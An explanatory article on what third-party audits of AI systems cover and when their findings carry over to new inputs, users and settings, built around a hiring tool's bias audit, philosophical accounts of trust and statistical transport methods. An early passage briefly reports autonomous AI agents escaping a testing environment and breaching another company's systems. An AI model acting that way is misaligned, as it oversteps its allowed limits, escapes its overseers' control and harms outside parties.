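# Trust in AI systems used beyond the conditions of their third-party audit

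## What does a third-party audit of an AI system cover?

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body independent of both the maker and the user assesses the system, or the company that makes it, against stated claims or standards. The practice is modeled on accounting, where outside firms check a company's books so that investors do not have to. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists New York City, California and the European Union among the places with recent laws on audits or related assessments. Even a thorough auditor examines one version of a system, with certain inputs, over a certain period. Other people then use the system on other inputs and for other purposes, often after its maker has changed it. Whether they can still trust it depends first on what the auditor examined.

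### Audit, evaluation, assurance, certification

The terms used in AI auditing are not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI, uses "assessment" as the broadest term. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a property of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and verification as checking one specific claim. An audit is more formal. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A language model's benchmark score is therefore the result of an evaluation, and it becomes audit evidence once an outsider compares it with a claim or a standard and signs a conclusion.

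"Assurance" has at least two meanings. Brundage and colleagues use it for the level of confidence that an audit's findings can support. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, whether the developer, the company that uses it or an outside firm does the work. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) follow accounting in distinguishing auditors, who look at outcomes, mostly after release, from assurance providers, who also look at the processes behind those outcomes throughout a system's life. They acknowledge that other researchers call both an audit. A buyer therefore cannot infer from the word "audit" alone that anyone examined how the developer builds and updates the system.

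Certification is a formal statement, often a mark, that a product, testing procedure or person meets a standard. The UK government considers certificates for auditors and their procedures, but not for AI products. Accreditation is the check that a certifying or auditing firm is competent.

The provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, often commissions the audit. A deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work, can also commission one. For example, the accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) engaged an auditor for a hiring tool that it had not yet rolled out. Readers include buyers, insurers, regulators and, in hiring, the applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of the latest bias audit of their automated hiring tools, so an audit of a provider's product can appear on a customer's website. The trading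 firm Jump Trading, for instance, hosts BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), which covers a product of the recruitment-software company Eightfold AI and uses data supplied by Eightfold's customers and their applicants.

In the rule that put the law into effect, NYC DCWP (2023), the city's consumer and worker protection department, defined an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement on all issues within the audit's scope. But that scope can be narrow. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information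 from their report. Lawmakers can also set the scope badly. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, gives New York's law as an example, because its audits appear too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

### The six audit conditions, in one hiring tool

Six audit conditions define what a third-party audit of an AI system covers: the system's version, its configuration, the inputs, the users, the setting and the period. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) for Eightfold's AI Interviewer, dated 29 June 2026, is detailed enough to illustrate them.

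AI Interviewer conducts screening interviews by voice. A language model writes questions from the job description, a feedback form and the candidate's CV, and speech software asks them and transcribes the answers. Another language model then scores the transcript from 0 to 5 on each of several criteria, and hiring managers see only the average. To test for bias, Eightfold calculated each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who scored at or above the median of the whole sample. It then divided each rate by that of the highest-scoring group to get the impact ratio. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Women had a scoring rate of 0.747 and men 0.754, so the ratio for women was 0.99. No group's ratio fell below 0.9, and the tool passed.

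Eightfold ran these tests itself. BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed staff and watched some of the analysis.

| Condition | What the audit covered | A change that falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | AI Interviewer, with no version number for its language models | Eightfold replaces the model that scores transcripts |
| Configuration | The most common job descriptions, with default questions and scoring criteria | An employer writes its own scoring criteria |
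| Inputs | 2,880 real applicants for age, 1,645 of them for gender; 1,666 synthetic interviews for race | Candidates whose accents the transcription software mishears |
| Users | Candidates' scores by gender, race and age, but not what recruiters did with the scores | Recruiters invite only the top tenth of scorers |
| Setting | Screening interviews, under New York City's criteria | An employer uses the interviews to decide promotions |
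| Period | Real interviews from January to December 2025; latest tests in May 2026 | Applicants in 2027 rehearse with chatbots that know the format |

Some of these cells rest on weaker evidence than they appear to. Eightfold had too little data on race for a meaningful test, so it had a language model play the candidate in twelve personas, such as "anxious" and "evasive", and signalled race only through the candidate's name. The race figures therefore don't reflect differences in accent between groups, which could well cause errors in a tool that transcribes speech. BABL AI itself notes the problem and warns that synthetic interviews may differ from real ones. The gender figures leave out 1,235 applicants whose gender Eightfold did not know, 43% of the total. The share is larger for the company's other main product, the Matching Model. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in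 full* (2026) reports that the model's gender comparison uses 23.8 million records and omits about 75 million.

The row on users matters because a scoring rate measures only how often members of a group score above the median. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, two groups with equal scoring rates can still get interviews at quite different rates.

An audit's findings also apply only to the questions the auditor examined. BABL AI examined whether scores differ between groups, along with Eightfold's governance and risk assessment. It did not examine whether high scorers go on to do the job well. Eightfold AI's own page about the audit, *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026), lists eight protected characteristics that the audit left out, including disability and national origin.

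Auditors who examine the same data can reach different verdicts if they ask different questions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that its false alarm rates differed between racial groups and called the tool discriminatory. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk in each group.

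### Three gaps between audit and use

If someone relies on AI Interviewer outside the conditions in the table, three different things may have gone wrong, and they are easy to confuse.

An audit may never have covered the way a system is being used. Eightfold tested only the default scoring criteria, so an employer who writes custom ones is outside the audit from the first day. The audit also did not cover candidates who stammer. A careful reader could have found these gaps on the day BABL AI signed the audit, and the remedy is further testing.

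A system may also change after an audit that covered its use. Eightfold might replace the scoring model with a newer one, with no visible difference on the employer's screen. Eightfold would know about the change, but the employer might not. Running the same test on the new version would largely establish whether the audit's findings still hold.

The conditions of use can also change while the system stays the same. Applicants might tell one another which answers score well, or a recession might bring in people with unfamiliar work histories. Eightfold's change log would not record either development, because nobody has changed the system. Repeating the old test on the 2025 interviews would produce the same pass, so only a test on new cases could show the difference.

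Real cases combine these problems. If a hospital adopts the tool for promotions next year, after two model updates and a shift in who applies, the use, the model and the applicants will all differ from those in the audit. Rerunning the old test would address only the model updates.

### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write such limits into the findings because an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state its validity conditions, the assumptions its conclusion depends on, and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

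In the scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues, a certification lists the assumptions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which users reach the system, and defines what counts as a material change. Somebody keeps the record of those assumptions current, and the company tells the auditor about upcoming changes. A material change downgrades or flags the certification until a review is done. A fixed expiry date is the simpler alternative. Because the parts of a company change at different speeds, the scheme also checks them at different intervals. Governance and safety culture are reviewed once or twice a year, a major release or serious incident triggers a fresh review, and automated monitoring tracks the live system's behaviour continuously.

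A finding in this style for AI Interviewer might hold for two named models, with default scoring criteria, in screening interviews, until Eightfold replaces either model. At present the clearest limit comes from the New York law, which requires the audit to have been done no more than a year before the tool is used. That limit is the same whether or not Eightfold rebuilds the tool.

The weak point of the proposal is the word "material". Accountants have thresholds for how large a misstatement must be to matter, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new certification for AI. They caution auditors against overreacting, since nobody can plan around a finding that every small patch voids. But if only big releases count, slow changes in behaviour will go unaudited.

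A second difficulty is that a lapse can be automatic only if someone records the condition it depends on. A provider can log a new model version but may have no record of how the applicants at a customer's firm have changed. The proposal also concerns companies that build frontier models and expressly excludes those that only deploy them. Automatic lapse therefore seems well suited to changes in the system but rather poorly suited to changes in the circumstances of its use.

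### What reports disclose today

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies. None gave criteria for when its findings would become obsolete. The criteria the paper suggests would take up a few lines: substantial further training of the model, a change in the system's components, or a change in the context of use. Seven reports specified the testers' access and resources, and three described how the organisation chose the testers or handled conflicts of interest. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, though usually in general terms.

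Test reports often omit the configuration too. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 public test results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the setting that controls randomness in the output. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores diverged beyond a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These are mostly benchmark scores, not audits, but auditors build on evaluations of this kind, and the disagreement suggests that scores may depend heavily on unrecorded settings.

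BABL AI discloses a good deal by comparison. Its report describes which settings Eightfold tested, where the data came from and which people the figures exclude. It omits the version of the models and does not list the events after which the finding would no longer apply.

### Why testing before release cannot foresee every use

Better reports would reveal the gaps but not close them, because some of the evidence does not exist before release. PwC's auditor used the firm's historical data because PwC had not yet deployed the tool. Eightfold's product was already in use, but the company still had to invent candidates to test it for racial bias.

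Vadlamani and colleagues add several more general reasons. A deployed AI system usually combines models, data sources and other software, and testing one component reveals little about how they behave together. The system's input data drift over time. Users adapt to its outputs, so releasing the system also changes its inputs. People also find unplanned uses. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and withdrew within a day after users steered it into posting abuse.

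The difficulty is greater for general-purpose models, because a teacher planning lessons and a programmer writing software use the same model for such different work that one overall figure may not describe either use.

Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that auditors should keep measuring a system after release and continuously estimate the risk that it breaks a stated limit on, for example, fairness or safety. This is difficult because someone has to decide which uses were reasonable before anyone can count failures in live use, and the correct answer needed to check an output often arrives late or not at all.

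## What can justify trust in a system that was not tested under your conditions?

People usually have to decide whether to act on a system's outputs without measurements from live use, because those come late or never. Suppose a recruiter at a New York hospital screens nurses with AI Interviewer, the Eightfold tool described above. Many of her applicants trained abroad and speak English with strong accents, which the audit did not test. If the transcription software garbles an answer, she sees only a lower average score, with no sign that a transcription error caused it.

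Philosophers have proposed several things that might justify her acting on those scores. They also disagree about whether to call this "trust".

### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg defines relying on something as acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing, as people do with seat belts and heating systems. Most philosophers think that trust requires something more, which *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, calls the "extra factor". Candidates include goodwill, commitment and responsibility. The difference is clearest when things go wrong, since a friend who reveals your secret has betrayed you, while a light bulb that fails is just a disappointment.

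In 2019 Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that worked on the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the argument. In this argument, an entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or a sense of moral obligation towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have none of these, so they cannot be trustworthy. They cannot be untrustworthy either, because the distinction does not apply to them.

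*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow, 2025) argues that if nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, this limits when its outputs can serve as reasons for belief. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a widely accepted view that collaborative science needs trust, not just reliance, and that such trust is possible only between agents who are accountable for their actions.

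Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think the objection builds too much psychology into trustworthiness. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes even if the car has no goodwill. On their account, to be trustworthy is to be disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its function. Others change the definition of trust. Zanotti and colleagues discuss work on medical AI by Ferrario and colleagues, in which a doctor at first relies on a system while updating her beliefs about how well it performs, and trusts it once she stops monitoring it. Zanotti and colleagues themselves would keep the word "trust" for AI, but treat trust in AI and trust in people as distinct notions with a common core.

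The recruiter's problem is much the same whichever side is right. She needs a reason either to act on the scores or to check them. Metzinger's objection matters more when something goes wrong, because "I trusted the tool" can draw attention away from the people who could have tested it on accented speech. Ferrario's definition fits her decision best, since she has to decide whether she may stop checking.

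### Contracts and warranted trust

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to do something in particular, which they call a contract. A contract can be any behaviour that the user expects, whether or not anyone has spelled it out, and it includes the context. A medical classifier might meet its contract for patients who resemble those in its training data but not for patients with rarer features. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can meet that contract. A person trusts the system if she believes it is trustworthy in this sense and accepts the risk that it will fail.

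A person's trust in a system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. We can test this by imagining that the system became better or worse at keeping the contract and asking whether the person's trust would change. Jacovi and Miller give the example of someone who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. The model may well be good, since a company with money for design often has money for engineering too. But if someone secretly degraded the model's predictions, the user would still trust it, so the trust is unwarranted even while the model works.

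Audits can produce warranted trust because they tend to pass capable systems and fail poor ones. Jacovi and Miller call this extrinsic trust, or trust in the evaluation scheme. It rests on the assumptions that the test cases represent the ones the user will meet, that those cases do not change much over time, and that passing means the system can keep the contract.

The audit of AI Interviewer tested roughly the contract that, with default scoring criteria, candidates of different genders, ages and races score above the median at similar rates. The recruiter is relying on a different contract, that a nurse's accent will not lower her score. Suppose Eightfold switched to transcription software that mangled every accented answer. The audit's race figures would stay the same, because only the candidates' names signalled race, and a recruiter who relied on those figures would go on trusting the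 tool. Her trust that accents don't affect scores is therefore unwarranted, even if the software happened to transcribe every accent perfectly. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for this last case when it notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

None of this makes the audit report false. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when AI agents may act on earlier results, distinguishes between whether a claim is reliable and whether using it is justified. In its example, an agent checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field. That record is still true of the old draft, but it does not justify submitting the new one.

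A user could score each of these contracts separately. *Trust in AI* (2022) defines the score as the subjective likelihood that a model will keep a contract, given the evidence about its behaviour. Users would then weigh the scores against the possible consequences to decide how closely people should supervise the system. The recruiter could give AI Interviewer a high score for treating men and women even-handedly, but would have little basis for scoring how it handles accents.

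The recruiter cannot tell by introspection whether her trust is warranted. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes trust in something that is trustworthy from trust that is well founded on the user's evidence, and points out that in practice people can rely only on their evidence. If the audit report were a skilful forgery, she could have well-founded trust in a useless tool.

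### A record of reliability

She might reply that the tool has worked well for thousands of other applicants. Computational reliabilism, a theory philosophers first developed for computer simulations, offers some support for this kind of reply. The theory holds that people can be justified in believing the outputs of an algorithm whose workings they cannot inspect if the process that produces those outputs is reliable, meaning that it gives scientifically valid outputs more often than not. Durán and Pozzi list the indicators of reliability: the system's technical performance (including validation and error rates), its grounding in established science, and its survival of debate among experts.

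Debate among experts can show which people a system works for. BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers then reported more herpes infections in certain groups of patients who took the drug, and the team behind the system became more cautious about recommending it for those groups.

But reliability is an average. If 5% of applicants have strong accents and the tool misjudges them all, it can still be right 95% of the time, which the theory would count as reliable. The recruiter could ask about a narrower process, scoring nurses with strong accents, but has no record of the tool's reliability there. Durán and Pozzi raise a similar worry about a diagnostic system that tells one cancer patient that they are healthy. The theory still counts the system as reliable, though its doctors might reasonably want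 to reconsider when to use it. The survey also warns of a "tyranny of the few", in which the few indicators that happen to be available dominate the verdict. An audit whose only performance figures are impact ratios seems open to that criticism.

### Understanding how the system works

Understanding how a system produces its outputs could in principle justify trust in more conditions than its record can, because someone with that understanding can work out what the system will do with unfamiliar inputs. Durán and Pozzi describe a method that measures how much each input influences a result. In their example, a model had classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as a low earner despite his $14,000 in capital gains. The method showed that his marital status, relationship and education mattered more than his origin.

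Such explanations often come from a second algorithm, which may itself be biased or mistaken, and checking it with a third raises the same problem. An explanation can also show how a model reached a result without showing that the result is correct. Jacovi and Miller add that understanding produces trust only in people who already have some idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like, which a layperson facing an expert's task lacks. *Trust in AI* argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas black-box interaction (observing how a system behaves without looking inside it) is both.

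The recruiter can infer that accents might matter just from knowing that a language model scores a transcript. That gives her a reason to doubt the scores but no reason to accept them, since she can't learn from a description of the design how well the software handles different accents. She might learn this from black-box interaction. If colleagues with different accents recorded the same good answers and got very different scores, she would have learned something that she could not have learned from the audit.

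### Trust in institutions

Most people can't run tests like that for every tool they use. They take medicines from doctors they have never met because they believe that licensing bodies, laws and professional norms constrain how doctors behave. Manzini and colleagues report that some philosophers call this attitude "confidence" and distinguish it from trust because it requires no beliefs about anyone's motives. On this view, people should prefer guarantees to trust when the other party, such as a company selling hiring software, may have competing interests. For AI assistants, Manzini and colleagues want evidence about the system's design, the company's practices and the outside bodies that oversee both.

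Jacovi and Miller say that trusting a model because one trusts its developer is really trust in people, by proxy, and that their definition of warranted trust does not apply to it. Such trust can be misplaced. Durán and Pozzi mention a fraudster who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients probably thought she was a competent professional because they did not know that she had never been to medical school.

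Institutional trust can fail the recruiter even when no one commits fraud. The auditor did not test accents, so the hospital's lawyers, the city's regulators and everyone else who accepts its report know no more about accents than the auditor did. If ten institutions rely on the same report, their approval adds no evidence to it. Institutions can still help in other ways, such as by requiring the provider to disclose known faults. Contracts and insurance can also make someone pay for mistakes, which gives that party a reason to test the system but does not replace a test.

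### Relying by default

All these grounds require somebody to have evidence in favour of the tool, but on another view the recruiter may need none. Drivers trust strangers to stop at red lights although they know nothing about them. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, take such cases to show that people are sometimes entitled to trust by default. They describe a dilemma between being "skeptics", who always demand positive reasons for trust and could hardly get through a junction, and "suckers", who never demand them.

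They resolve this by tying the default to norms. If a norm requires someone to do something, others may trust them to do it without positive evidence, unless a defeater, meaning a reason for doubt, cancels that entitlement. This works because people generally obey norms, partly from habit and partly because others punish violations. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Responders often reject very unequal offers even though they lose money by doing so, and proposers tend to offer something like a 60/40 split. A person who trusts does not need to know about this evidence, as long as trust of this kind is in fact reliable.

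Defeaters include facts a person should have known. Simion and Willard-Kyle imagine someone who trusts pedestrians in Glasgow to use the designated crossings. If pedestrians there routinely ignore them, a person who has lived in the city for six years should have noticed, and loses the default entitlement to trust even if they failed to notice. Higher stakes make this entitlement easier to lose, since even a small chance of injuring someone matters.

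The argument may not extend to machines. Simion and Kelp can derive norms for a machine from its function, but transcription software does not fear disapproval. The people at Eightfold presumably do, so the default seems to fit them better. The recruiter may presume that they have not concealed a known fault. This is weaker than presuming that the tool can handle accents, because they may never have checked whether it can.

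Another tradition is stricter about what people may assume without evidence. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Crispin Wright, limits entitlement to "cornerstones". These are assumptions that people must make before they can investigate a subject and cannot support with evidence without circular reasoning. "People are generally trustworthy" is one example. "This software understands Filipino accents" would not qualify, because a recruiter can check whether it does.

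### Two meanings of "normal"

Simion and Kelp hold that a thing functions properly if it works in the way that reliably fulfils its function in normal conditions. "Normal" could mean usual or what the designer had in mind. Their account has room for both meanings because it recognises two kinds of function. A design function comes from the maker's intentions, while an etiological function comes from a history of success that helps explain why things of that kind still exist. A knife has both, since its maker meant it to cut and people have kept making knives because they cut.

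When people rely on an audit, the normal conditions are those that the audit, the instructions or the contract assumed, and in which people use the system without fresh checks. These conditions need not be common. Default scoring criteria would be normal in this sense even if most employers wrote their own. Accented speech is common in a hospital, but it is not normal in this sense because the auditor did not examine it. Similarly, a recruiter may be right that her applicants are typical for nursing, but that does not show that the audit covered applicants like them.

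Simion and Kelp would at least give the recruiter grounds for complaint. They describe a cancer-detecting AI that, by design, cannot recognise the simplest tumours. It works as designed but is still untrustworthy, because such systems exist to find tumours and that function overrides the design. By the same reasoning, an interview scorer that fails on common accents is a bad one whatever its specification. But that a tool ought to work is poor evidence that it will, so the recruiter still needs a history of success in conditions like hers.

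Functions may also be the wrong source of obligations in hiring. Employers may keep buying interview scorers mainly because they save time, and a tool can save time while treating some applicants unfairly.

### Doubts that the user cannot recognise

Trusting a system by default until there is a reason for doubt gives little protection to someone who would not recognise the reason. In *Prior to Trust*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2024) imagine two people who have the same evidence that an image classifier is good at identifying wolves. The classifier then labels a husky as a wolf. One of them, a dog trainer, rejects the label, while the other accepts it. Both are right that the classifier is reliable overall, but only the trainer has the background knowledge to see the mistake.

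The recruiter is in a worse position than the layperson because she never sees the picture. Other drivers can see someone run a red light, but when software mistranscribes a nurse's answer, the recruiter sees only what looks like a weak candidate. So her not noticing any errors is hardly evidence that the scores are sound.

Whether the recruiter keeps her default entitlement depends partly on what she ought to know. The problem with accents is in the audit report, so if it is her job to read the report, she has lost the entitlement, whether or not she read it. If the report had instead given her no cause for concern and Eightfold had quietly replaced the transcription software last week, she could not have known, and nobody could fairly blame her for using the scores. But the hospital could still wrongly reject a nurse because of them. The default would still excuse the recruiter, but it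 would no longer give her much reason to expect the scores to be right, because Simion and Willard-Kyle justify default trust by its reliability, which hidden failures undermine.

Some philosophers would therefore shift part of the burden to the system. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that a trustworthy source must not only be accurate but also be able to identify and communicate the conditions under which it is less reliable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that deferring to a system is irrational if it misses reasons for doubt that a competent human would recognise. A human interviewer who can't make out an answer asks the candidate to repeat it. AI Interviewer could do the same, or flag doubtful transcripts for the recruiter to check. Without some such safeguard, users who cannot spot failures seem justified in relying on the system by default only if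 someone else can spot those failures and has a duty to report them.

### Should users ever stop questioning?

A stricter response is to give up the default and have users question every output. Nobody then has to draw a line between normal and abnormal conditions, but the tool loses most of its usefulness. If 300 nurses each give a 20-minute interview, listening to all of them takes the recruiter 100 hours, as long as conducting the interviews herself. Simion and Willard-Kyle call the refusal to trust "immobilizing" in cases like the junction, and Manzini and colleagues warn that people who trust capable assistants too little may miss productivity gains. Questioning outputs also doesn't help much without expertise, since a layperson could examine the husky for hours and still mistake it for a wolf.

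The paper *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") describes one form of trust as an attitude of not questioning. It argues that people can have this attitude towards AI, but never blindly. They should remain vigilant, that is, disposed to suspend their trust when signs of malfunction appear. This vigilance does not include actively searching for such signs, which is incompatible with trust according to the paper.

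This is good advice for the dog trainer, who will notice a mislabelled husky without trying. It is less useful to the recruiter, who would not see signs of malfunction unless she looked for them. She could listen to a random 15 of the lowest-scoring interviews and compare them with the transcripts. That would take about five hours and probably reveal an obvious fault but not a subtle one. By the paper's definition, she would not be trusting the tool while she checked it, which seems right because she does not yet have good reason to. If the transcripts proved accurate, she could reasonably stop checking until Eightfold changed the software or a different group of nurses began to apply.

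## When does an audit result carry over to new inputs, users or settings?

If the recruiter checks 15 interviews and finds no errors, she has evidence about this year's nurses at one hospital. The finding's external validity depends on whether it also holds for other cases, such as next year's applicants or a hospital in another city. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for experiments on how access to AI affects people, uses the test from older social science of whether a causal relationship holds "over variations in persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes". In an AI study, the treatment includes the model version, which can change within weeks. The guidelines therefore treat a single study as evidence about one configuration rather than about AI in general.

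External validity has to be judged separately for each conclusion an audit draws. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that a benchmark score can strongly support a prediction about new questions built from the same template but provide little evidence about open-ended professional work. Evidence about robustness is just as specific, according to Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. An image classifier that handles random noise may still fail in fog. Similarly, the gender figures for AI Interviewer may well hold at a second New York employer that uses the default criteria, despite the gaps in the race figures.

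### Three kinds of shift

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on an employee's work email and then used on personal email. The personal mailbox may contain more messages from friends, even though what counts as spam is the same. Statisticians call this change in the inputs covariate shift. Spam may also be rarer in the personal mailbox, even if it looks the same in both, which is a prevalence shift. The relation between input and outcome may change too. For example, an invitation to a trade fair might be ordinary mail at work but spam at home.

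Many differences between an audited setting and a new one don't change a system's error rate. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) introduces the idea of "prediction error modifiers", which are features associated with a model's errors. For example, if transcription software is equally accurate for 25-year-olds and 60-year-olds, a hospital can use the audited error rate even if its applicants are older than those in the audit. But it can't use that rate if the software makes more errors on accented speech and more of its applicants have accents.

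### Reweighting the audited cases

Suppose an auditor had tested AI Interviewer's transcription on 1,000 interviews, 50 of them with strongly accented candidates. The software garbled an important answer in 10 of those 50 interviews and in 19 of the other 950, so the overall error rate was 2.9%. At the recruiter's hospital, 40% of applicants have strong accents. The audit can still yield an estimate for the hospital if each audited case counts in proportion to how common its kind is there:

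error in the new setting ≈ average over audited cases of [q(x) / p(x)] × loss

Here p(x) is the share of audited cases with features x, q(x) is the share of such cases in the new setting, and the loss is 1 for a garbled interview and 0 otherwise. Each accented interview gets a weight of 0.40/0.05, or 8, and each of the others gets 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. The 10 accented failures then count as 80 and the 19 others as 12, which gives an estimated 92 garbled interviews in 1,000, or 9.2%. The hospital can calculate this from the audit results and its own mix of applicants, without correct transcripts of its interviews.

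*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the two assumptions behind this formula. The first, called overlap, is that every kind of case in the new setting had some chance of appearing in the audit. If the auditor had tested no candidates with accents, there would be no failures among them to weight. The second is that the relation between input and outcome is the same in both settings, so a strong accent has to garble answers as often at the hospital as it did in the audit. That could easily be false if the audited candidates were mostly French and the nurses are mostly Filipino.

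Making one of these assumptions more plausible can make another less plausible. Splitting "strong accent" into French, Filipino and Nigerian accents makes it more plausible that the software treats each group the same way in both settings, but it also leaves some groups with one or two audited interviews, or none.

Even if both assumptions hold, the estimate can be imprecise. The error rate for accented candidates rests on 10 failures in 50 interviews, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%, and the hospital's overall rate could be from about 6% to 14%. With dozens of features, analysts can no longer count the cases of each kind and have to model the odds that a case with given features comes from one setting or the other. If that model is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. Morrison and colleagues therefore add a second model, which predicts the loss directly from the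 features. With enough data, their combined estimate approaches the right answer if either model is correct. They used it to estimate how a lung cancer model built on data from a screening trial would perform among everyone in the United States eligible for screening.

The correction can also fall short in practice. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) concerns audits of whether an outsider can tell which records a model was trained on. Applying such an audit's result to different data requires the same two assumptions. In tests on several datasets, including one of images in different styles, the basic correction was sometimes too small, which can make the audit's bound stronger than the evidence supports.

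### A worst-case bound

An auditor who does not know which cases a system fails on can still ask how bad the new setting could be. The total variation distance between two settings is the largest difference, over all possible sets of cases, in how often a set occurs. Accented candidates made up 5% of the audit and make up 40% of the hospital's applicants, so the distance on this feature is 0.35. As long as the relation between input and outcome has not changed,

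error in the new setting ≤ error in the audit + total variation distance

For the hospital, that gives 2.9% + 35%, or about 38%. The bound is true, but it is about four times the reweighted estimate of 9.2% because it allows for the software failing on every additional accented candidate. Redko and colleagues give a looser version that adds a term for how much the correct answers differ between the settings.

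Real recordings differ in microphone, background noise and voice, and when compared in that much detail, hardly any recording from one hospital resembles one from another. The total variation distance between the two hospitals' recordings is then close to 1, so the bound allows a failure rate of up to 100%. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from a finite sample. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) explains that the bound is pessimistic because it allows for errors on any set of cases, whereas a given type of model can err only in certain patterns.

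A tighter bound on a model's error in the new setting counts a difference between settings only if it could change how often two models of the same type disagree. Auditors can estimate the size of these differences by training a classifier to tell audited cases from new ones. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the differences are small. But the bound also includes the error of the single model that does best across both settings, which nobody can measure without correct answers for cases from the new setting.

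*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes pairs of problems that produce identical data in the original setting but require different answers in the new one, so a method that learns only from the original data cannot guarantee a low error on both. Some recent methods use unlabelled cases from the new setting and may abstain from making predictions there, which seems a sensible option for an auditor too.

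### When the outcome is rarer

A change in how common a condition is, called prevalence shift, can invalidate an audit result even if the system works exactly as well as before. Suppose a medical test flags 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who do not (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic where 20% have the disease, the test flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones. The probability that a flagged patient has the disease, called the test's positive predictive value, is therefore 180/260 at this clinic, or about 69%.

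Now someone uses the test to screen the general population, where 2% have the disease. Out of 1,000 people, it flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy, so the positive predictive value is 18/116, or about 16%. An auditor could truthfully report 90% accuracy in both places, but a doctor who treated every flagged person would usually be right at the clinic and wrong about five times in six in the general population.

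*AETHER* reports this effect for an AI tool that uses smartphone video to check the blood supply of transplanted tissue. In the study, 24% of cases had a problem, and 71% of the tool's alarms were correct (its positive predictive value). If a more realistic 5% of cases had a problem, the projected share of correct alarms would fall to about 29%, while the share of correct negative results would rise from 94% to about 99%. In routine use, the tool would therefore be useful mainly for ruling problems out, and staff would need to confirm an alarm before acting on it.

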